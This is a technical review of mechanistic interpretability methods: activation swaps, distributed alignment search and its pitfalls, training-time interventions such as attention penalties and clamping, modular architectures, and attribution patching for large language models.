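A variable can be spread across several neurons. Suppose a network represents a number as the sum of two neurons, with values 1 and 3 on the base input and 6 and 2 on the source input. The number is 4 in the base and 8 in the source. Replacing only the base's first neuron with the source's gives 6 + 3 = 9, which matches neither input. Replacing the base's sum with the source's and keeping the base's difference of −2 sets the neurons to 3 and 5, which transfers the 8 without changing anything else.

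Distributed alignment search finds such directions automatically. If h is a layer's activation vector and the columns of R are perpendicular vectors of length 1, the swap is

h_new = h_base + R(Rᵀh_source − Rᵀh_base)

The swap replaces the part of h that lies along the columns of R. Researchers freeze the network's weights and adjust R by gradient descent to make the network's answers after the swap match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. They then measure IIA on pairs they did not use to fit R.

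### Does a transformer learn to carry?

Lu, Schmidt and Zhao, in *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?*, used this search to test the binary algorithm above. Theorists had already shown that a small transformer could implement it, but a trained network might have found another solution. Lu and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on a random half of the 65,536 sixteen-digit binary numbers, and the networks got every number in the other half right. For each variable, the search looked for a single direction at four places in the network, using 2,000 pairs for training and 1,000 for testing. These are the average scores over five seeds:

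| Place in the network | Input digit (B) | Carry (C) | Output digit (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first attention layer | 98% | 53% | 52% |
| After the first MLP | 83% | 96% | 59% |
| After the second attention layer | 72% | 69% | 64% |
| After the second MLP | 66% | 92% | 97% |

Each variable scored highest where the theory predicts. Copying a digit from elsewhere in the input requires attention, and the two logical operations belong in MLPs. The 96% for the carry is the most informative figure. The 97% for the output digit is weak evidence because any network that solves the task must have a direction after its last MLP that determines whether it outputs 0 or 1.

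Lu and colleagues interpret scores near 50% as chance, but this is doubtful for a trained network. They used only pairs in which the variable differs, and for those the algorithm always predicts the opposite output digit, so a swap with no effect would score 0%. The 53% score for the carry after the first attention layer means the swap flipped the digit about half the time, so it does not show that the layer contains no relevant information.

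Linear probes could read all three variables with at least 97% accuracy, but swapping activations along the probes' directions gave an IIA of only 68–82%. The direction that best reveals a variable to a probe is evidently not always the one that later layers use. On an untrained network, the search scored only 50–51%, so a single direction was not enough to impose the algorithm on random weights.

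Another control is harder to interpret. Lu and colleagues changed the algorithm so that Y is 1 only if B and C are both 1, which is wrong. The score for Y dropped to 52%, but the scores for B and C stayed at 98% and 96%. By the definition of IIA, they should have dropped too. When the carry is 0, setting B to 1 makes a network that adds correctly output 1, but the wrong algorithm predicts 0. For sixteen-digit numbers, a correct network should agree with the wrong algorithm on only about 44% of swaps of B. Lu and colleagues explain that they altered only the rule for Y, so they may have scored B and C against the correct rule. If so, the control tests the rule for Y but not whether swaps of B and C can expose a wrong algorithm.

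They also repeated the search at checkpoints throughout training. The networks had memorized the training numbers by about step 1,800, but the lowest of the three scores stayed below 60% until about step 12,500. It passed 95% at around step 18,600, when accuracy on new numbers passed 99%. The input digit became swappable first, then the carry and then the output. One would expect this order if the algorithm produced the generalization, but the evidence is only a match in timing. Testing whether the algorithm's formation caused the generalization requires an intervention during training.

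### Following a chain of variables

*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) studied a longer computation. Each program has sixteen assignments, such as b=8, q=b and z=q, which form chains of up to four steps, followed by a query for one variable. To find z, the network has to follow the chain from z to q to b to 8 and ignore the other chains. A 12-layer transformer got more than 99.9% of new programs right. A second network, trained without 10% of the variable–number combinations, did about as well.

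To follow the number through the main network, Wu and colleagues made a source program that differed only in the digit at the end of the chain, for example a 3 instead of the 8. They replaced the activation at one position in one layer with the activation from the source program and checked whether the network answered 3. With ten possible digits, general damage to the network would rarely produce that answer. In most programs, the number moved along the chain one assignment at a time, mainly in layers 6 to 9, before reaching the query. One head, 8.3, took part in both the second and third steps, which suggests that the network reuses a component for the same subroutine at different stages. The number was harder to trace in the longest chains, so the account of those is less complete.

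They also looked for separate subspaces for numbers and variable names. They first found the directions along which the activations varied most, then used classifiers to select 10 that predicted the number and 26 that predicted the variable name. Swapping activations along only these directions gave the intended result 92.17% of the time for numbers and 87.08% for names. They did not tune the directions to produce the intended answers, the way distributed alignment search does, so these results are stronger evidence than the same scores from that method would be.

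Probes alone would have been misleading here too. Wu and colleagues tried to read the value of every variable from the activations at the end of each line, but even at the best layer they got the right value for only 30.87% of the assigned variables. The network moves the values it needs between positions, which the swaps could detect, and apparently does not keep a full table of variables.

The swaps also revealed a shortcut. When the answer was on the first line, an early layer often copied that number straight to the final position, without following the chain. The network learned this shortcut early in training, when its accuracy was only 56%, and kept it after learning the general method. The shortcut affected accuracy outside the training distribution. When the answer was on a later line, accuracy stayed high for programs of 2 to 25 lines, but when it was on the first line, accuracy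 fell sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17. An accuracy of 99.9% can therefore come from two algorithms used on different inputs, and a researcher who reports only an average IIA may not notice.

### One adder for numbers and variables

Neither of these studies directly tests the mechanism behind success on withheld combinations. Lu and colleagues held out numbers at random, and Wu and colleagues report swaps only for the network trained on all the combinations. Exoo and colleagues' assign-and-add network was almost always right on withheld number pairs and on variables in new places, but their evidence about the mechanism includes no swaps between inputs.

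The proposed explanation is that the network generalizes because it has one addition module for both plain numbers and variables. When the input is b=17 followed by 14+b, the 17 attends in the first layer to the b just before it, and the equals sign attends to the two things being added, 14 and b. In the second layer, the equals sign attends to the 14 and to the number whose variable matches, the 17. The second attention head then adds a transformed copy of each number to the residual stream. If T(x) is the transformed copy of x, the MLP receives approximately T(14) + T(17) and computes 31. When both numbers are plain, no lookup is needed, but the MLP receives the same kind of vector. On this account, the network can add a withheld pair when one number comes from a variable, because the MLP's computation does not depend on where the number came from.

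Most of the evidence for this is observational:

- The attention patterns show the equals sign attending to the correct numbers in the second layer.
- The vector entering the MLP has a cosine similarity close to 1 with T(x) + T(y), meaning that the two point in almost the same direction.
- Inputs that ask for the same sum, such as 3+4 and b+4 with b=3, also produce vectors with a similarity close to 1.
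- Probes cannot read the answer before the MLP but can read it afterwards.
- The inputs to the MLP's neurons follow the wave patterns that earlier studies had found in networks that learned modular addition.

The isolated circuit is a more direct test. When Exoo and colleagues fed T(x) + T(y) straight to the MLP, the circuit was 99.94% accurate, which shows that the MLP *can* add almost any two numbers in this form. The claim that it does so for variables in the full network depends on the cosine similarities. Together, the two results are persuasive, because an MLP's output depends only on the vector it receives. But two vectors with a similarity close to 1 can still differ slightly. That difference could encode whether a number came from a variable, and small changes in an MLP's input can change its output greatly.

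A swap in the full network could settle this, but not one that replaces the whole vector entering the MLP. Suppose a researcher takes that vector from the run on 3+9 and puts it into the run on 14+b, with b=17. The network would answer 12 instead of 31, as the shared-adder account predicts, but it would also do so if it had separate adders for numbers and variables. Nothing after that point uses information from any other position, so the swap reproduces the end of the run on 3+9 and is useful only for checking the code.

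A better test replaces only one of the two numbers. The researcher removes what the second attention head copied from b's 17 and inserts what it copied from the 9 in the other run. The vector now combines the 14 from one run with the 9 from the other, so the predicted answer is 23. If the network handled numbers and variables differently, this swap should often produce a different answer. The reverse swap puts b's 17 in place of the 9 in 3+9, and the predicted answer is 20. To test the lookup separately, the researcher could leave the numbers alone and change which variable the network looks up at the equals sign. With c=5 also in the input, switching from b to c should change the answer to 19.

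### Directions that work by accident

Searching for a direction that produces the predicted answer brings a new risk. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate it with a network that copies its input x through three hidden neurons:

(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The first neuron varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so only the third carries the signal. Suppose a researcher swaps along the direction that combines the first two equally, with a base of 1 and a source of 5. The difference between the inputs along h₁ activates the dormant h₂, and the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as the researcher would expect from swapping the input variable, even though the swap left the third neuron unchanged.

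Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. When the model completes a sentence with one of two names, some heads in layers 7 and 8 use the position of the wrong name to steer later heads away from it. Distributed alignment search found a direction for this position in the layer 8 MLP, although earlier work had suggested that this MLP contributes little. It found another in the residual stream, which all the position information has to pass through. The table shows how much each swap reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average, which is the intended result of the swap.

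| What they swapped | Reduction in the lead | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP: direction from the search | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream: whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream: direction from the search | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

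The "disconnected part" of an MLP direction is the part that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero. This matrix maps 3,072 activations to 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions have no effect on the rest of the model, which gives the search many ways to find accidental directions. When Makelov and colleagues removed the disconnected part, the MLP direction lost most of its effect. Swapping the entire MLP activation did not help at all. For the residual-stream direction, they removed the part that the three main name-copying heads cannot read, and this direction passed both checks. They also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

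Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed distributed alignment search, disagreed with this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They point out that removing the disconnected part can also lead to rejecting a correct direction. In the toy network, the direction of h₃ is correct, but part of it counts as disconnected because raising h₃ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Without that part, a swap from 1 to 5 gives only 1.8, so the correct direction appears to fail. They also regard changing 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, since IIA in their own work is often around 85%. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components contribute to this signal, so a component that removes almost half of the lead matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

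The objection to the disconnected-part check is correct, and failing that check should count as a warning, not a refutation. But the objection does not explain the result for the whole MLP. If the MLP normally passed on the name's position, swapping its entire activation should have moved the answer towards the other name, but the answer moved slightly the other way. Wu, Geiger and colleagues would treat a confirmed case as a discovery about latent causal structure in the model. That may be reasonable, but showing that the model could use a pathway does not show that it normally does. Researchers who find a direction in an MLP or a single head should therefore also report what happens when they swap the whole component. If only the direction works, other parts of the component may normally cancel its effect, or the search may have activated a dormant pathway.

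### Matchings that fit any algorithm

Distributed alignment search looks for straight directions, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows more flexible matchings, which could capture variables that a network might represent in a curved or otherwise non-linear way. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without any limit on flexibility, the test is uninformative, because any algorithm for a task then matches any network that solves it. The proof relies on fairly mild assumptions, mainly that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, that some activation in each layer can produce each possible answer, and that the network has enough neurons in a suitable order to hold the algorithm's variables.

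In the proof, the function that matches activations to the algorithm's variables can compute those variables itself. If every input produces a distinct activation in a layer, a flexible enough function can identify the input from that activation, calculate the algorithm's variables, and produce a new activation that makes the rest of the network output the answer the algorithm predicts. The swap then succeeds even if the network never computed those variables.

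This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models on sentences with two names, using an algorithm that first determines the order of the names. With non-linear matchings, IIA reached 100% in models with random weights. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer matching network scored almost perfectly at every checkpoint, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. Linear matchings came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model. On a simpler task, which asks whether two pairs of items are both equal or both unequal, the most complex matching scored over 80% on an untrained network.

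The theorem doesn't apply if the search is limited to linear matchings, but such a search may reject a correct algorithm if the network doesn't represent the variable linearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose between a simple matching with a lower score and a complex one with a higher score, and they recommend deciding case by case. They also found that linear matchings sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that even these can learn part of the solution. Lu and colleagues restricted the matching much further, to a single direction, and their result for the untrained network shows that this was strict enough to prevent such learning there.

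### Several algorithms for one network

Even when the matching between algorithm and network is simple, more than one algorithm can fit. Sutter and colleagues cite Méloux and colleagues (2025), who showed that many algorithms can match the same network. Sometimes these algorithms are compatible because one is a less detailed version of another, but they can also be incompatible.

In a simple example, a layer has three neurons that hold the numbers a, b and c, and an output adds them all at once. One algorithm computes a + b and then adds c, while another computes b + c and then adds a. Suppose the base is 1, 2, 3 and the source is 4, 5, 9. Swapping along the direction for a + b changes the neurons to 4, 5, 3 and the output to 12, as the first algorithm predicts (9 + 3). Swapping along the direction for b + c changes them to 1, 6.5, 7.5 and the output to 15, as the second predicts (1 + 14).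 Both algorithms score 100% on every pair, using one linear direction each, even though the network adds the numbers in no particular order.

Testing more locations might help here, though testing more pairs would not. In a transformer that reads from left to right, the position of b can't contain b + c because c has not yet appeared. The first algorithm becomes much more plausible if a swap at that position transfers a + b to the final answer and, once the sum has formed, swapping a and b separately at their original positions has no effect. Researchers should therefore look for a swap on which the proposed algorithm and at least one serious rival predict different answers. The rival needs to be plausible because a wrong algorithm that scores 50% is a weak control if nobody would have proposed it.

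### Testing the matching on withheld combinations

For studies of composition, the most useful restriction is to test the matching on combinations that were not used in the search. Sutter and colleagues tried a version of this with the two-name sentences. The non-linear matching scored poorly when the test sentences contained none of the names from the search, which showed that it was a product of the search and not a general account of the model. This check is not enough by itself, because Makelov and colleagues' MLP direction still had its effect when they tested it on new names and sentence templates.

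The assign-and-add network would allow an especially strict version of this test. A researcher could learn the direction for the second number using only swaps that create permitted pairs, then test it on swaps that create pairs withheld from both the search and the network's training. If 14+9 is a withheld pair, replacing b's 17 with 9 should still give 23. A matching that had only memorized answers for particular pairs could not produce that answer. Running the same search on an untrained network would show how often the matching could succeed without trained weights. Swapping the whole contribution of one number would guard against a dormant direction.

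## Changing the structure during training

Researchers apply ablations, masks and swaps to a network after training. These methods can show that the network uses a component and what the component computes. To test how a structure's formation affects what a network learns, researchers need to compare training runs in which the structure develops with runs in which it does not. Ablation can't provide this comparison because the network has already learned the task with the structure in place. To find out whether the network could have learned the task another way, researchers have to intervene during training.

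### What tests on a finished network leave open

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) use two ideas from biology to explain why ablation can mislead. Some traits are side effects that never served a purpose, as the human chin may be. Others are vestigial, like the tailbone. A head could become vestigial if later parts of the network learned to cancel its output. If the head adds 3 to an activation and a later head subtracts 3, the two have no net effect. Removing either one alone leaves an error of 3, so ablating them separately would make both look necessary.

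A structure can also matter during learning and then stop mattering. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that this happens with induction heads. Chen and colleagues cite a possible case from vision research, in which networks needed neurons selective for one class of image, but only early in training. A researcher who ablated such neurons only after training would wrongly conclude that they had never been important.

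*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in four domains. With all three ablation methods used, removing the neurons most important for one domain always reduced performance in that domain more than removing another domain's neurons did. This is good evidence that the trained model is specialized, but even better evidence about a finished network would not show whether it could have learned the same tasks without specializing.

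### Suppressing and promoting attention to syntax

Chen and colleagues trained models built like BERT-Base, a 12-layer language model from 2018 that learns by filling in hidden words. Some attention heads in these models specialize in one grammatical relation, such as the link between a verb and its object, and the researchers manipulated this specialization during training. To measure it, they picked the best head for each relation and counted how often its strongest attention, in either direction, linked a word to the word it modifies.

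In ordinary training, this score jumped as prediction error fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. Shortly afterwards, the models improved sharply on BLiMP, a test with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. In each pair, such as *These patients do respect themselves* and *These patients do respect himself*, the model should give the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

The order of events suggests that the heads made the grammatical ability possible. Yet across 25 BERT models trained with different seeds, the researchers found no significant correlation between the attention score and either BLiMP accuracy or prediction error. They report R² values of −317 and −2821, which can't be squared correlations because those are never negative. Even a correlation of zero across 25 models would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.40 to 0.40, so the data don't exclude a moderate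 relationship.

They then added a term to the training loss:

L(x) = L_MLM(x) + λ Σ_i Σ_{x_j ∈ D(x_i)} γ(x_i, x_j)

L_MLM is the usual error in predicting hidden words, and D(x_i) is the set of words that depend grammatically on word x_i. In *ugly nests*, for example, *ugly* depends on *nests*. γ is the strongest attention from x_i to x_j in any head, plus the strongest attention in the other direction. A positive λ penalizes attention between grammatically related words, and a negative λ rewards it. If the strongest attention weights between *ugly* and *nests* are 0.7 in one direction and 0.4 in the other, γ is 1.1, and a λ of 0.001 adds 0.0011 to the loss.

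These are the results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds. The researchers fine-tuned each model on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks.

| Attention to syntax | Prediction error | GLUE score | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

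Suppression prevented the sudden improvement in grammar but did not remove all grammatical ability. The suppressed models still scored above 0.50 on BLiMP, the score expected from guessing, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these models eventually learned other ways to represent some grammar. General damage is unlikely to explain their lower score, because the promoted models were worse than the suppressed ones at predicting words and on GLUE, but were as good at grammar as the ordinary models.

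Promoting the structure did not improve grammar either. The models seem to need a certain amount of attention to syntax but not benefit from more. This would support a claim about the structure's formation, but not the claim that models with more of it do better. It would also help explain the lack of correlation, if all 25 models had enough.

The suppressed models briefly did better than the ordinary ones. Their error dropped suddenly at around step 6,000, well before the ordinary models' error fell steeply. Chen and colleagues infer that attention to syntax competes with another strategy, which probably relies on words from the wider context. They therefore tried suppressing the structure only at the start of training.

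Penalizing attention to syntax for 3,000 steps produced a small, statistically significant gain, but the researchers chose that stopping point from several because it gave the lowest test error. The gain was no longer significant when the models were trained for longer. Ending the penalty during the sudden drop at around step 6,000 had a larger effect and produced the worst models. When the penalty lasted longer than that, the usual jump in attention to syntax never occurred.

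### Holding activations fixed while the network learns

A penalty discourages a structure but doesn't determine how the network changes in response. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) intervened more directly by overwriting chosen activations at every training step. They call this clamping, and took the idea from optogenetics, which lets neuroscientists control selected neurons in a living brain.

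The transformers had two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. Each input contained two images, each followed by its label, then a third image of the same class as one of the first two. The network had to give the label for that class. Labels changed from one input to the next, so the network could not memorize them. Some first-layer heads recorded at each label which image came before it, and induction heads in the second layer found the matching image and copied its label. The network reached 99.99% accuracy on its training task and generalized well to new images and to pairs of labels that had never occurred together in training.

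Singh and colleagues first ablated second-layer heads in the finished network. Removing the strongest induction head lowered accuracy by about 1%, and removing any other head had almost no effect. But when they removed all the second-layer heads except the strongest, accuracy was still about 98%. Removing only the strongest head had understated what it could do, because the other seven heads together did about as well without it.

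They then trained new networks from scratch with only one second-layer head switched on. Each of the eight heads learned the task almost perfectly, though more slowly than the full set. So no particular head was necessary for the ability to form, and the extra heads mainly sped up learning. The experiment doesn't show that a network could learn the task without any induction head. Testing that would require preventing the matching pattern in every head.

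Clamping can also supply a part that the network would otherwise have to learn. In a simplified version of the paper's example, a network's output is the product abc, its target is 1 and its loss is ½(1 − abc)². Gradient descent then increases a in proportion to (1 − abc)bc. If all three numbers start at 0.1, this quantity is about 0.01. If a researcher holds b and c at 1, it is 0.9, about 90 times as large. In ordinary training, a rises slowly at first because b and c are small, and then rises suddenly.

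The transformer's accuracy also stayed near 50% for a while and then rose abruptly. When Singh and colleagues supplied perfect matching from the first step, so that the network had to learn only to copy the label, the loss fell smoothly. They clamped different parts in turn and identified three whose interaction seems to produce the abrupt rise: recording the previous item, finding the match and copying the label. Adding more image classes delayed the matching but not the copying, and adding more labels did the reverse.

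Testing checkpoints from an ordinary run would have missed this. Even with perfect matching inserted into each saved checkpoint, copying still seemed to emerge abruptly, because the network had learned to copy while its matching was poor. Intervening at a checkpoint tests only what the network can do at that moment, so it can't show how the network would have learned under different conditions.

Clamping activations is safer than clamping weights. Singh and colleagues also gave new networks a fixed first layer from a trained network. The second layer learned much faster when both networks had started from the same seed, because networks with different seeds store the same information along different directions. A poor result with borrowed weights might therefore reflect this mismatch rather than the absence of the structure.

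Clamping is practical only when a researcher knows what the clamped activations should be, as in a two-layer network with a well-understood circuit. A penalty just requires a score that the training procedure can increase or decrease.

### Changing the architecture

An explanation of why a network fails to generalize can also suggest a change to its design. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained eight-layer transformers on facts about invented entities, of the form "Ann's boss is Bo" and "Bo's city is Rome", along with conclusions such as "the city of Ann's boss is Rome". The networks had to produce each answer in a single step. For 5% of the facts, the training data included the fact but no conclusion based on it.

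The networks fitted the training data after about 14,000 steps. At that point, they got at most 9.2% of new conclusions right, even when the facts behind them had appeared in other conclusions. Accuracy on new conclusions from such facts approached 100% after about 50 times as much training. Accuracy on conclusions from the 5% of facts that had appeared only by themselves stayed at zero even after two million steps.

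Activation swaps suggested why the network got some conclusions wrong. The lower layers look up Ann's boss and the upper layers look up Bo's city, so the upper layers need their own copy of the second fact. But training does not push the network to store a fact there if the fact never serves as a second step. The first step worked even for the conclusions the network got wrong, since its middle layer contained the right intermediate entity. Wang and colleagues also trained networks to compare an attribute of two entities, such as age. In that task the lower layers look up both facts in parallel, and the networks did generalize to facts they had seen only in isolation.

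If this explanation is right, giving the upper layers access to the facts in the lower ones should help. Wang and colleagues made the last four layers use the same weights as the first four. The network then began to answer the questions on which the standard design had scored zero, although it learned these much more slowly than the other questions.

This is strong evidence for the explanation because it predicted which change would help. However, sharing weights also halves the number of distinct layers, which might improve generalization for some other reason. One could test this by sharing weights between neighbouring layers instead (first and second, third and fourth, and so on). This network would have the same number of distinct layers, but its lower and upper halves would remain separate. If the explanation is right, it should still fail.

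Building modules into a network does not guarantee that they divide the task in a useful way. Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, studied networks whose output is a sum of modules:

ŷ(x) = (1/√K) Σ_j ŷ_j(Û_jᵀx)

Each module ŷ_j receives only a small projection of the input x, selected by Û_j. The researchers derived how much data such a network needs when the task is also a sum of this kind. Under simplifying assumptions, the amount grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions for an ordinary network but doesn't depend on that number for a modular one.

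When the task was to learn a sum of sine waves, modular networks with random starting weights did worse than ordinary networks. Modular networks did better only when Boopathy and colleagues first used the training data to choose what each module should receive, and they then did nearly as well as networks given the true projections. Both kinds of modular network had the same architecture, so comparing them isolates the match between modules and task better than comparing different designs could.

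The method also helped networks classify several images at once, including combinations of classes that were absent from training. The evidence is weaker on a harder version of the sine-wave task. The average error was 0.393 with the chosen initialization and 0.555 with a random one, with standard errors of 0.099 and 0.136 over five trials. If the trials were independent, the difference is smaller than its standard error. All of these networks were fully connected, so the results are only indirect evidence about transformers.

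Kerce (2026), in *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision*, tried to make modules easier to detect by training every layer to predict the next token. For a network with L layers, numbered from zero, the loss is

loss = CE_{L−1} + 0.1 Σ_{ℓ=0}^{L−2} ((ℓ + 1)/L) CE_ℓ

where CE_ℓ is the prediction error at layer ℓ. A control network had the same six-layer architecture, data and settings but was trained only on the final prediction. Kerce's hypothesis was that ordinary training produces backup pathways, which hide the effect of removing a head, and that the extra supervision would prevent this.

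Ablating selected heads changed the probability of the right answer 5 to 23 times as much in the supervised network as in the comparison network, but these ratios are unreliable. The ratio of 23 comes from changes of +1.15 and +0.05 percentage points on 50 questions about what a pronoun refers to, and both 95% intervals include zero. The other tests used only 8 and 16 cases. For capitalization, the paper reports changes of −11.4 and −2.1 points in one place and −2.7 and −0.7 in another.

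Kerce also removed the same numbered heads from both networks, but separately trained networks may use different heads for the same job. A small effect in the control may therefore mean only that another head does that job there. The paper doesn't report repeated runs with different seeds or test new combinations, so it doesn't establish whether the supervision made the network more modular or whether greater modularity would help it generalize.

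### A training experiment for Liu's claim

Liu's suggestion that specialized layers may be necessary for compositional reasoning is a natural candidate for the method that Chen and colleagues used. The researcher would add Liu's specialization score to the training loss of the six-layer models:

L = L_task + (λ/6) Σ_ℓ V_ℓ

V_ℓ is the variance of layer ℓ's attention across relationships in the parse tree. Liu appears to report each layer's share of the total variance, but V_ℓ has to be the variance itself. A positive λ suppresses specialization and a negative λ promotes it.

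The grammar should produce trees of different shapes, as Parley's does. Otherwise the penalty would discourage any attention to particular positions, even if that attention had nothing to do with the tree.

As a control, some networks should receive a penalty calculated the same way but with the wrong tree, borrowed from another string of the same length. This keeps the typical distances between related tokens but breaks the link with the string's actual structure. Both penalties discourage attention that depends on distance, but only the real one specifically discourages attention that follows the string's tree. Trees for two strings of the same length will agree about some pairs of tokens, so the researcher should choose borrowed trees that agree with the real one as little as possible. Using several borrowed trees is better than using one. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026)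 applies a similar principle to ablation, comparing each set of heads with five random sets that have the same number of heads in each layer.

The real and control penalties should push the weights equally hard, but the same λ may push much harder in one condition than in the other. At each training step, the researcher can rescale the control penalty so that its gradient has the same length as the real penalty's. If the real penalty's gradient has a length of 0.02 and the control's has a length of 0.005, the control needs a factor of 4. The strength should also match in each layer, because the same total change could fall mostly on different layers. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) uses a related control, which adjusts every update so that all layers change by the same proportion of their weights.

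Testing two strengths of penalty, two of reward and a λ of zero would show whether the effect grows with the strength of the penalty or reward. Each of the four non-zero settings also needs a control, which makes nine conditions, or 90 runs with ten seeds each. Using the same ten seeds in every condition lets the researcher compare each network with the λ = 0 network trained from the same seed. If the differences within these pairs have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the 95% interval for the average effect is about ±7 points with ten seeds and ±25 with three.

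The main measure should be accuracy on new combinations of known rules with the rule frequencies unchanged, which Liu calls gen-same. Accuracy on held-out strings from the training distribution would show whether the harm is specific to new combinations. A small pilot should check that the measures can vary. *Refit the Probe* (2026) planned to correlate a statistic with six levels of training supervision, but the statistic had the same value at all six, so the correlation was undefined.

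The table gives the main possible results, assuming that the penalty and reward really do change the specialization score.

| Real penalty | Real reward | Control penalty | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new combinations falls as the dose rises | Accuracy rises | Little change | Specialization helps the ability form, and more of it helps more |
| Accuracy on new combinations falls | No change, or a fall | Little change | The network needs some specialization to learn, but more does not help |
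| Accuracy on new combinations falls | Any result | A similar fall | Constraining attention does harm, whether or not the constraint follows the tree |
| Accuracy falls equally on new combinations and familiar kinds of string | Any result | Little change | Specialization helps learning in general, with no special role in composition |
| No change | No change | No change | These networks can learn to compose with much less specialization |
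| Accuracy on new combinations rises | Accuracy falls | Little change | Specialization competes with a better method |

The second row resembles what Chen and colleagues found for grammar. As with ablation, the fifth row would count against Liu's suggestion only if the experiment could have detected an important effect.

The timing of the penalty should vary too. Separate runs could each apply it in only one of Liu's three training phases. If suppressing specialization early did lasting harm but suppressing it late did none, specialization would be important for learning the ability but not for keeping it.

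The researcher could test individual layers by clamping their attention. In some runs, every head in the masked model's last layer would attend equally to all positions from the first training step, and in others only after training. If the late change destroyed accuracy on new combinations but networks with the early change learned to handle them, the normally trained network would rely on that layer's attention even though it could have developed the ability without it.

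### When a penalty changes more than its target

The main objection to these experiments is that training changes the whole network, so a penalty on one structure may affect the behaviour through changes elsewhere. A reward might encourage a helpful structure but do more harm in some other way, for example by making attention less flexible. The structure would then look harmful even though it helps, as can also happen with a correlation. This could explain the poor results of the models in which training promoted attention to syntax.

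A network can also reduce its penalty without giving up the structure. Chen and colleagues' penalty term depends on the strongest attention in any head. If one head gives a related word a weight of 0.7, replacing it with two heads that each give 0.35 halves that part of the penalty, but the two heads together can pass on as much information. A network that learns a behaviour despite such a penalty may therefore still have used the structure to learn it.

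Chen and colleagues accept that their measure of attention to syntax may not capture exactly what matters, only something closely associated with it, but they argue that their penalty targets syntax specifically. They also varied when the structure appeared by ending the penalty at different times, and grammar consistently improved after the structure appeared. A general side effect of the penalty would not readily explain this pattern. But any other structure that recovered when the penalty ended would have shown the same timing, so the timing can't separate attention to syntax from other structures that the penalty held back.

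Comparing interventions with different side effects can help here. Suppose a penalty lowers Liu's score by 0.02 and accuracy by 10 points. If the lower score causes the drop in accuracy, and the relationship is roughly linear, a clamp that lowers the score by 0.04 should lower accuracy by about 20 points. If accuracy fell by only 3 points, then at least one of the interventions would be affecting accuracy in another way, or the score would not be measuring what matters for accuracy.

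The researcher should also record what else changed, including the training loss, the size of the weights in each layer and how widely the heads spread their attention. To find out if a suppressed network still tracks the tree by other means, they could test whether swapping synonymous groups of tokens changes its activations, as Cagnetta and colleagues did. If such a network composed well and treated synonyms alike, it would have learned the grammar's hidden structure without the attention pattern that Liu measured.

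## Running the tests on large language models

Current large language models can combine what they have learned to complete long tasks in which each step depends on earlier results, and they do a growing part of this without writing the steps down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Researchers still have to find out how such models do this, and most of the tests that work on a small transformer are harder to run on a large one.

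### What changes with scale

In a small experiment, the researcher writes the training data and can withhold a sum such as 14+9. A large model's training data are usually secret, and even a researcher who had them would have to rule out every text that states the answer in different words. A model that can name the capital of the state containing Dallas may have combined two facts, or it may have read a sentence that mentions both Dallas and Austin. Equivalent programs in the fine-tuning data caused the same uncertainty about results on LiveCodeBench.

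Two kinds of test avoid part of this problem. In one, the prompt contains arbitrary facts, such as who owns which object, so the model can't have memorized the combination. In the other, researchers change a fact by fine-tuning the model and then ask it questions that depend on the new version.

Large models also have too many components to test one by one. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, whereas Vicuna-33B, an open model with 33 billion parameters, has 3,120, spread over 60 layers of 52. Those form almost 4.9 million pairs of heads, not counting any neurons.

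Retraining is the hardest part to scale up. The experiment outlined above for Liu's claim needs 90 training runs, but developers can rarely afford to train a large model more than once, so researchers also can't compare models trained from different seeds.

### Estimating thousands of patches at once

Attribution patching replaces most of the patched runs with an estimate. Let a be a component's activation in the run to be patched, a′ its activation on the other input, and M the measure of the output, such as a logit difference. Then

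effect of patching ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a

The gradient ∂M/∂a is the rate at which M changes for small changes in a. One backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust weights, gives this gradient for every component. By contrast, exact patching of every head in Vicuna-33B would take 3,120 runs for each pair of inputs.

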